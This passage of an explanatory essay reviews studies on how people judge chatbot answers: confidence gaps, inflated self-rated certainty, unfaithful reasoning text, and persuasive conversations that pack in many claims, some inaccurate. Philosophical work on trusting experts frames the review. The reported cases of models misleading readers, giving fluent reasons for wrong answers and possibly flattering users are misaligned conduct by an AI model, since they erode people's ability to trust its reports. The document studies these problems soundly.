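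The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which the participants never saw. For the exam questions, this was the probability that the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and took the probability of "true". In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the model's ordinary wording:

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
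|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in ECE the calibration gap and the difference in AUC the discrimination gap. People could tell right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance, about as well as the reader in the worked example. The models' internal probabilities separated them much better, but the explanations did not convey that information.

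GPT-4o mini had a calibration gap of only 0.02 but the largest discrimination gap of the three models, at 0.19. People's overall trust in it was nearly as well calibrated as the model's own confidence, yet they were no better at finding its errors. This result should not be attributed to the model being newer, because it was tested on a different kind of question.

The calibration figures also depend on how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included many questions on which the model was unsure. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 from which they came. Someone who trusted the model the right amount on ordinary trivia would therefore have looked overconfident in this experiment. The discrimination gap is a more robust result because the AUC doesn't depend directly on the share of right answers.

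In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third kind had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People trusted the long explanations most and the bare statements least. But length was no sign that an answer was right, and the extra words did not help people find the errors. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements.

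The phrases about certainty had a large effect on people's confidence, so matching them to the model's internal confidence could help people judge its answers. When answers included "I am not sure" for low internal confidence and "I am sure" for high, people's AUC rose to 0.69 for GPT-3.5, 0.65 for PaLM 2 and 0.69 for GPT-4o mini, and their ECE fell to 0.15, 0.23 and 0.11, respectively.

These gains are probably somewhat too high. The researchers simulated the remedy after the experiment by keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to fit the model's confidence, so no participant read matched explanations throughout. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, which is still clearly better than the 0.59 people achieved with ordinary wording.

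However, getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones did not lead participants to better answers. On the exam questions, they also gave their own answers and chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording did not change this, because most participants didn't know the subjects. Readers who rightly doubt an answer still need a way to find the correct one.

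All three models are long out of date, so we can't assume these gaps are the same size in current assistants. Experiments from 2026 with newer models address how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy and what people do when a chatbot is wrong.

### Asking a model how sure it is

A reader who can't see a model's internal probabilities can ask how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, give reasons not to accept the reply without question. They tested six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on exam questions, before and after the developers had trained them as assistants. With that training and the chat format, average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but the average expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' internal probabilities also rose, from 0.06 to 0.22.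 Most of the increase in ECE came from the training and a little from the chat format.

They then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. Each model received a question with a proposed answer and rated its confidence that the answer was right. The answer appeared either in the user's message or in the place of the model's own reply. The experimenters did this for all four options, so the model's "own" answer was often one it would not have chosen.

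The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the experimenters measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". With GPT-5.2, a newer commercial model, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without set options, but was usually smaller.

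Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The six open models were overconfident, more so when the options appeared as the model's own than when they appeared as the user's. Their confidence added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, in the first case and between 135% and 243% in the second.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret this difference in confidence as a kind of self-consistency. A model normally produces an answer because it has given that answer a high probability, so an answer's appearance in the model's own turn of the conversation would raise its confidence in that answer. They point out that a tendency to agree with the user would have had the opposite effect. The interpretation is plausible, but their experiments are stronger evidence for the difference in confidence than for its cause.

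This seriously limits how well stated confidence works as a guide. In an ordinary chat the answer is always the model's own, so someone who asks "How sure are you?" gets the inflated figure. The figure also moves by many points in response to something unrelated to whether the answer is right. If a chatbot claims to be 90% sure, the reader can't conclude that nine in ten such answers are right unless somebody has checked that chatbot's record.

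The researchers suggest presenting the answer as the user's own. A reader could open a new conversation, paste in the question and answer as if he had written both, and ask how likely the answer is to be right. For the six open models, this framing lowered the ECE on the exam questions by between 0.10 and 0.26 on average, depending on the method. But lowering the models' confidence in every answer mainly improves calibration. Their confidence in right and wrong answers generally overlapped, so the new figure may be lower without helping the reader identify which answers to doubt. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers at least doesn't rely on the model's description of itself.

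### The "cognitive surrender" study

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports that the accuracy of people who used AI fell by two-thirds, from 27.5% to 9.2%, while their certainty more than doubled. beSpacific's *How AI makes people confidently wrong* gives matching figures, except that it misreports the fall in accuracy as a drop "by one-third". It calls the process cognitive surrender, a term from a separate study by Shaw and Nave, where it means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

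Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Anyone could decline to answer. Some participants could also get answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions it nearly always got wrong.

In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In the last experiment its answers appeared without anyone asking for them, and the share fell from 35% to 1%. Only the third experiment, with 812 people, measured confidence. Half of its participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one:

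| Group | Average confidence (0 to 100) | Right answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment for accuracy | 29.6 | 28% | 17% |
| AI, no payment for accuracy | 75.9 | 10% | 1% |
| No AI, payment for accuracy | 37.7 | 33% | 21% |
| AI, payment for accuracy | 73.5 | 17% | 2% |

People's average confidence was within five points of their actual score without AI, but 66 points too high with it, or 57 if they had money at stake. The payments led people to consult the AI slightly less often (on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4) and answer more accurately, but hardly made them more willing to decline to answer. In two later experiments, the researchers repeated the payment rule at every question, and people with AI declined 7% or 8% of the time, still far less than the 39% to 41% among people without AI.

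People's reliance on the advice could have been sensible delegation to a tool they had reason to think reliable, even though the advice was nearly always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the errors rule this out, but the participants had no way of knowing how the researchers had picked the questions. Someone who had found chatbots right about three-quarters of the time on factual questions would have had good reason to report a confidence of 75. The participants may therefore have reasonably relied on the usual record of such systems when judging six very unusual questions.

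The fall in right answers is harder to excuse. If people had used the AI only where they knew nothing, they would have scored at least as well as the group without it. Some must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out, so they failed to spot wrong advice even when they had knowledge of their own to check it against. But part of the fall may come from the scoring. For the question about which vehicle a character called Monica drives, the researchers accepted "a car" as well as the full answer, a blue Toyota Aygo. Step 3.5 Flash named a Fiat 500, so someone who guessed "a car" could score a point that someone who copied the AI's answer would miss.

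The researchers also put the six questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026. The models often answered correctly, but all three got the question about Monica's car wrong. ChatGPT's answer was a scooter, Claude's was a different Toyota, and Gemini's was that she had no car of her own. People who ask current assistants about films will see such errors much less often than the participants did.

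Shaw and Nave's first experiment, with 359 people, is closer to ordinary use because their chatbot (GPT-4o) was right about half the time. People without it solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, which averages to about 51%. Average confidence was 77% for people with access and 65% for people without it. Access therefore raised accuracy by about 5 points and confidence by 12. People were already overconfident by about 20 points without the chatbot, and access to it made them somewhat more so.

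People followed the faulty chatbot's wrong answers 80% of the time, but some of them would have made the same mistake alone. The puzzles were of a kind that has a tempting wrong answer, and the chatbot gave that answer.

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" just as much when the AI is usually right. If they do, they will often be right to. Someone with an assistant that is right 99% of the time has little reason to leave a trivia question blank. But answering as readily would be a mistake on a question about a drug dose, where one error is worse than the trouble of a hundred checks.

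## Explanations and arguments that convince when the answer is wrong

A reader who can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence can still look at its reasons. Assistants usually add supporting facts or a worked solution to their answers, and some also show the reasoning text the model generated before answering, or a summary of it. This should help, because reasons give the reader much more to examine than a bare "yes" does.

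### Why reasons ought to expose errors

An explanation gives a reader who goes through it at least a chance to find the fault in a wrong answer. If every statement in an argument is true and the conclusion follows from them, the conclusion is true, so an explanation of a wrong answer must contain a false statement or a gap. The reasons for walking to the car wash were true, but they left out that the car had to be there too.

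Readers can use an explanation to check an answer only if they can judge the reasons it gives. Many people also assume that these reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether people find the explanation coherent and understandable) and utility (whether it helps them achieve their goal, such as making a correct decision). A plausible explanation can be unfaithful, and it may then give people unjustified confidence in the answer.

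Someone who can check a proof line by line doesn't need it to be faithful, because a valid proof shows that the answer is right however the model found it. Faithfulness matters to a reader who can't check everything and takes the explanation as a sign of how carefully the model worked. If a chatbot recommends a painkiller and adds that it has considered the patient's kidney disease, a patient who knows no pharmacology relies on that claim being true. But the model could have produced the same sentence even if the kidney disease had no effect on its choice.

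People readily take an AI's explanation as an account of how it reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine saw its responses this way, at least in part, some because it worked step by step and others because it cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed. One thought developers had trained ChatGPT to write text that looks like an explanation because users find it useful.

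*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites several experiments in which models' written reasoning did not reliably reflect what determined their answers. The paper's own study shows that readers can badly misjudge this. Some participants saw the reasoning DeepSeek R1 had generated before answering. Others saw an explanation by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which was given only the question and R1's answer and told to explain why the answer was correct. Asked whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, participants said yes 57% of the time for R1's reasoning and 83% for V3's explanation. V3 had no information about how R1 had reached its answer, so its explanation, though plausible, could be faithful only by luck.

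### What explanations do to readers' judgement

Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 American adults. The questions each had two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. Each participant saw eight answers from a fictional model called Theta, half of them right. To write the explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct, and then asked it why the wrong answer was correct. It produced a suitable paragraph in both cases. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

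| What came with the answer | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report that the difference was not significant, so the explanations mostly made people more willing to agree, whether the answer was right or wrong. Links to sources were more useful. When shown without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

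These links were unusually good, since they led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate. But participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of this gap may exist because careful people click more.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would mean that about half do. Participants still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it didn't. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so part of this difference may come from the questions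 themselves.

Palod and colleagues tested people on harder material. They gave high school graduates, 25 in each of five conditions, eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. R1 had answered half of each person's problems correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

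| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and R1's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the reasoning text accepted right answers 15 points more often than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong ones equally often. If we again treat accepting an answer as high confidence and rejecting it as low, the AUC is 0.53 for the answer alone, 0.60 for the reasoning text, and 0.60 for arguments on both sides. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the reasoning text and the one-sided arguments were "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides improved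 people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, and two-sided arguments lowered it by 7. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so either difference could easily be due to chance, and the paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons. The study is better evidence that explanations failed to protect people from wrong answers than that explanations made people more likely to accept them.

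Two-sided arguments may still be useful, but a model can write weak ones. In the paper's worked example, R1's answer is right, and the case against it mostly lists mistakes someone could make in the calculation, such as getting a sign wrong. The list gives no evidence about whether R1 made them, so a reader who can't do the calculation learns only that mistakes are possible.

When people found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly, because most of the answers that came with such reasoning were wrong. A reader's confusion would have been a fair warning about the answer here, and much more informative than a sense of having understood. But readers who get lost in an explanation may be inclined to blame themselves, as with the vague sentences that seem deep.

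### When explanations help

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of explanations. The researchers gave 80 people ten logical reasoning questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. People who saw only the answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones, and they rejected 27.5% of the wrong ones and chose the correct option. With ChatGPT-5's explanations, these rates rose to 89.2% and 47.5%.

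These participants got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answers and 60% for ChatGPT-5 by itself. The improvement over ChatGPT-5 is notable because people working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone. However, the participants still left more than half of ChatGPT-5's errors uncorrected.

One likely reason for the difference is that readers can check the reasoning on LSAT questions, because everything needed to answer one is on the page. If an explanation depends on the passage mentioning "some" lawyers and not "all", the reader can look at the passage. Rereading a question about the population of Brazil doesn't help the reader check the answer. The engineering problems also contain all the necessary information, but most of Palod's participants lacked the mathematics to use it.

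Results from that study fit this account. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. Those who thought they might with more time judged correctly 47% of the time with the answer alone and 61% with arguments for it. The arguments made less difference for those who said they could not solve the problem at all (47% and 51%), and those who knew the answer immediately did well either way (80% and 77%). So an explanation may help most when readers can follow an argument they couldn't have produced themselves. But some of these groups were very small, and R1's own reasoning text helped even people who said they could not solve the problem.

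Explanations did not help in Cohen and colleagues' other experiments, which asked people to work out the missing panel of a visual pattern, even though here too everything needed to solve the puzzle was on the page. In one experiment, 27 people answered, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, which was written for some puzzles and a heatmap of the image for others. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation. In a second experiment, people who read written explanations recovered from only 16% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI support, though the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

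Perhaps a description in words is hard to check against a pattern of shapes. The written explanations for the puzzles also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and may have been worse. The chance to check explanations doesn't easily explain another result from the LSAT study. A group that read explanations by human experts could check them against the passage just as well, but recovered from only 36% of the errors and got 55.5% of the questions right. Participants rated ChatGPT-5's explanations as clearer, so clarity probably matters as well as the chance to check. The LSAT study is a good reason to doubt that explanations merely persuade, but with only 20 people in each group, it is a poor basis for estimating how much they help.

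People can accept wrong AI answers even when the evidence is a click away. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people reviewed an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open two documents the AI had used, in the same window, and could either use the verdict or ask for more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. It made no significant difference whether they also saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty or neither.

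All participants in this study had access to the documents, so it can't show that the documents caused the good results. Errors were also easier to avoid than in Kim's experiment, because participants could ask for more research instead of having to answer. Still, it is encouraging that 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The figure was 83% among those who saw no explanation, but 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Some readers apparently treated the explanation as a substitute for the evidence.

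Warren and colleagues removed the names of the documents' sources, and participants used the format, the language and especially the presence of statistics to guess how reliable the sources were. A statistic is easier to check than a vague statement, but an unchecked statistic is no more likely to be true.

### Persuasion by weight of facts

Explanations usually support an answer the reader asked for, but a chatbot can also argue for a position the reader rejects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. The average condition moved people 9.4 points further than a control group that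 had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

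Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and 62% were accurate. With the other strategies it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. In the combination of model, training and instructions that the team estimated to be most persuasive, conversations averaged 22 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. The overall average was between five and six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A listener would therefore have heard six or seven false claims instead of about one. (Another language model rated the accuracy of the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.)

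Across all their conditions, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded people more than accurate ones, once they took the total number of claims into account. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make information up, and it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Presumably the inaccuracies arise because a model that has to keep making factual claims runs short of accurate ones.

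These models are now old, but newer ones persuade in much the same way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with skilled human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, while the AI shifted them by 12.9.

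The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers then made the AI write at human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the debaters, who had received some coaching by then. Because length and speed changed together, this result can't show which mattered more. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

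The AI could change people's actions as well as their opinions. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21. But when the researchers contacted participants in the political experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on giving had also disappeared after four and a half months.

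### Being persuaded and being misled

A person is persuaded if an argument changes his mind, and misled if it leaves him with a false belief or with a view that a fair account of the evidence wouldn't support. Political opinions can't be checked against an answer key, so a shift of 12.9 points doesn't by itself show that anyone made a mistake. Some participants may have changed their opinions because they learned something true. Someone can also be misled without being persuaded, for example if he keeps his opinion of a housing policy but remembers a false figure about rents.

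In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked listeners how far they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Listeners rated their partner as a whole, so these results don't show which claims they came to believe, but they suggest that listeners had little ability to filter out the false ones. Even an expert would struggle to check 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, which is one every 23 seconds.

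How much harm this does depends on the model. Some models in that study were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A listener who can't tell which claims are true is better off with an accurate AI than with a careless canvasser, even if the AI is more persuasive.

Accurate claims can also mislead if they all support one side. The models in these experiments were instructed to argue for one position. An ordinary user can unknowingly have the same effect by asking why a low-carbohydrate diet is best instead of whether it is. In Kim's experiment, ChatGPT was asked questions of this form and gave reasons for all twelve wrong answers as well as all twelve right ones. When a question assumes its answer in this way, a model's supporting reasons are no more a sign of truth than its clear prose is.

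An explanation's content can still be evidence of whether the answer is right. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations for right answers did, so a reader who spots a contradiction should become much more suspicious. Finding none after a careful read is weaker evidence, because three-quarters of the explanations for wrong answers had no contradictions either. On these small numbers, a reader who starts at even odds should move to only about 57% confidence that the answer is right. To become much more confident than that, the reader has to compare Brazil's population with a figure that didn't come from the explanation.

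## Expert authority and the reader who is not an expert

Many readers can't check an answer against an independent one. Someone who asks whether two drugs are safe to take together may not know where to find another answer, or may not understand it if he finds one. He then has to judge the speaker instead of the statement. Plato raised this difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) worked out what evidence such a reader could use.

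### The novice's problem

Goldman defines an expert in a field as someone who has many more true beliefs about it than most people, or fewer false ones, and can use them to answer new questions. A reputational expert is someone whom many people believe to be an expert, whether or not he is one. A novice either has no opinions in the field or doesn't trust them enough to use them. The problem arises when two supposed experts contradict each other and the novice must decide which to believe while still a novice.

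Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge, hold that people may accept what others tell them without special evidence, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Goldman replies that facts about the speaker can still change whether a listener should believe him. Suppose you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while a man nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. You may well believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Similarly, a reader who knows that language models tend to invent answers about rarely mentioned facts has good reason to doubt a model that tells him an obscure person's birthday.

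Burge's principle also doesn't help when two speakers disagree, since the novice can't believe both. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help the novice choose: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and appraisals by people who can judge expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Chatbot users usually get an answer from only one source, so they have to decide whether to believe it at all, but the same kinds of evidence are relevant.

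### Arguments and the manner of arguing

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if he can. A claim about Brazil's population is exoteric for anyone with an atlas, while a claim that one drug slows the breakdown of another in the liver is esoteric for most patients. If every premise is exoteric and the reader can follow the steps, the argument itself justifies the conclusion, whether a person or a language model wrote it, but experts' arguments mostly rest on esoteric premises.

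A novice who can't assess the premises may still learn something from how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent answers none of hers, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that she knows more. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. He also cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for it, as in adversarial courts.

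A user who argues with a chatbot and finds that it always has a reply has learned very little about whether it is right. A human expert who has run out of good replies may hesitate or concede the point, but a language model can generate another fluent paragraph in seconds, even to defend a wrong answer, as ChatGPT did in Kim's experiment.

### When several models agree

Suppose a reader asks a second chatbot and gets the same answer. Goldman uses probability theory to work out how much the agreement should count. Let H be the claim, X the event that the first source asserts it, and Y the event that the second source does. After hearing both, the reader should multiply his odds on H by

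[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first fraction is what the first source contributes alone. The second compares how often the second source agrees with the first when the claim is true and when it is false. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. A follower agrees with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so the second fraction is 1 and his agreement adds nothing, even if a thousand other followers also agree. The same holds for a follower who repeats only 40% of the guru's opinions, if he repeats them at that rate whether they are true or false.

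An example with invented numbers shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose a model asserts a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. A reader who starts at even odds should be 90% confident after the model asserts the claim. If a second, equally good model errs independently and agrees, his confidence should rise to about 99%. But if the second model agrees with 95% of the first one's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, its agreement should raise his confidence only to about 93%.

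The true figures will depend on the models and the question, but there is good reason to expect shared errors like the one in the car wash test, because developers train their models on much of the same public text and some train one model on the output of another. Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation, so even a reader who knew nothing about him could conclude that at least two of the titles were wrong.

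The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects Goldman's general principle about opinions that are not independent. He argues that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion might count for something if he compared several gurus before choosing one, because his choice is then some evidence that the guru is generally reliable. Similarly, a developer may train a small model on a large one's output because the large one did well on tests. The small model's agreement then reflects the developer's good opinion of the large one, but it is almost no evidence about whether the large model is right on a particular question.

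### Credentials and commercial interests

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement too, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider fundamental. Credentials are not always a good guide to expertise, even in people. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, which cast serious doubt on practitioners' expertise despite their many qualifications.

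A language model's closest equivalent to a credential is its score on a professional exam. When a person passes such an exam, much of the pass's value comes from the other abilities that people who pass usually have. A newly qualified doctor has spent years around patients as well as textbooks, so we can expect her to ask more questions when a man with chest pain wants an antacid. A model with the same score may lack those other abilities. Exam questions also state the relevant facts, which patients often leave out because they don't know what is relevant. And if the questions or close variants were in the training text, the model may have earned part of its score from memory. An exam score is fair evidence of how a model will do on new questions of the same form, but much weaker evidence of how well it will advise a patient.

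To illustrate how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies with nonprofit funding but only 5% of those funded by drug companies. The company that trains a model also has products to sell, so readers have reason to be cautious about a chatbot's comparison of its maker with a competitor, and about test scores that a company publishes for its own model. The company also gains if people enjoy the answers and come back, which could favour flattery.

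No company benefits when its chatbot miscounts migrants or invents a dissertation title. The absence of a motive to lie removes one of the main worries about a human witness, but it should reassure a chatbot user much less, because a model can produce false statements that serve no one's interests.

### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Novices can check some of an expert's past answers because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can judge it) later. In his example, ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether a predicted solar eclipse would occur in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but people there will be able to see for themselves on the day. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the car runs after the repair. Repeated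 success is hard to explain as luck when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks an effective medicine from tens of thousands.

This is the most useful of the five kinds of evidence for judging language models, and in one respect it is easier to get for models than for people. Testing organisations routinely put 1,000 questions to a model and mark the answers, which no patient could do with a cardiologist.

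A model's track record is hard to rely on because models change. Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen so quickly that readers can learn little about current models from last year's results. Goldman says novices can infer that people trained by a proven expert will probably be good too. Similarly, a new model may deserve some trust because its predecessor did well. But changes that improve a model at one task can make it worse at another. A track record also covers only certain kinds of question and certain instructions, such as those on whether the model may decline to answer.

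A reader's own experience is a much rougher guide. Suppose he has checked 30 of a chatbot's answers and found no errors. If it were wrong one time in ten, a run like that would happen only about 4% of the time, so he can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 10%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, he would have to check about 300 answers without finding an error, and few people will check that many. The answers would also all have to come from the same version of the chatbot and concern similar questions.

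Some philosophers are less hopeful than Goldman. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) grants that novices are unlikely to be able to settle an expert dispute on its merits, but argues that we should stop looking for a solution of Goldman's kind. The pessimism is easiest to accept for someone like a juror, who, as Goldman says, can't leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses' records. Chatbot users are often better off because they can take the time to look for published tests. If the tests don't cover their question, though, they are in much the same position as the juror.

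### Dennett and his imitation

A reader who has no such record may judge an answer by whether it sounds like an expert wrote it. In 2023, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues published an experiment testing how well a model could imitate an expert. They took GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and trained it further on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher best known for his writing on consciousness. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model. Participants then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

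The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answers from the machine's 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well. The 98 ordinary research participants, who had to pick out the answer of an "actual human philosopher", scored near chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own.

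The experts did better than this last result may suggest. Their wrong choices, 49% of the total, were spread over four machine answers per question, so they chose Dennett's answer about four times as often as the average machine answer. They could recognise his thinking fairly well, while people without a background in philosophy hardly could. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3 is far behind current models. A current model would presumably imitate Dennett better, though someone would have to repeat the test to find out.

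The result is good evidence that a novice can't rely on an expert manner, since even a model this old could imitate one well enough to fool ordinary readers. It leaves open whether the model's answers were true. Participants judged who had written each answer, and an answer could imitate Dennett perfectly but repeat one of his mistakes, or be quite unlike him and still be right. There was no agreed list of correct answers to mark them against, and one would be hard to draw up for philosophy.

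### What a speaker's name adds

People also respond to the name or title attached to a statement. In *The Einstein Effect* (Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2022), 10,195 people from 24 countries read obscure, meaningless statements that the researchers attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. The scientist had more authority in every country. This was true of both religious and non-religious people, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Scientists carry greater credibility than spiritual gurus* (2022).

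It can be reasonable to give a scientist more credit for a statement one doesn't understand. Scientists often say things that are obscure to outsiders but meaningful to colleagues, so a novice who judges by the speaker will often be right. In this experiment the statements had no meaning, so the preference for the scientist could only reflect the label. But comparing the scientist with the guru can't show whether the scientist label raised the statements' credibility or the guru label lowered it. To test that, some participants would have had to read the same statements with no speaker named.

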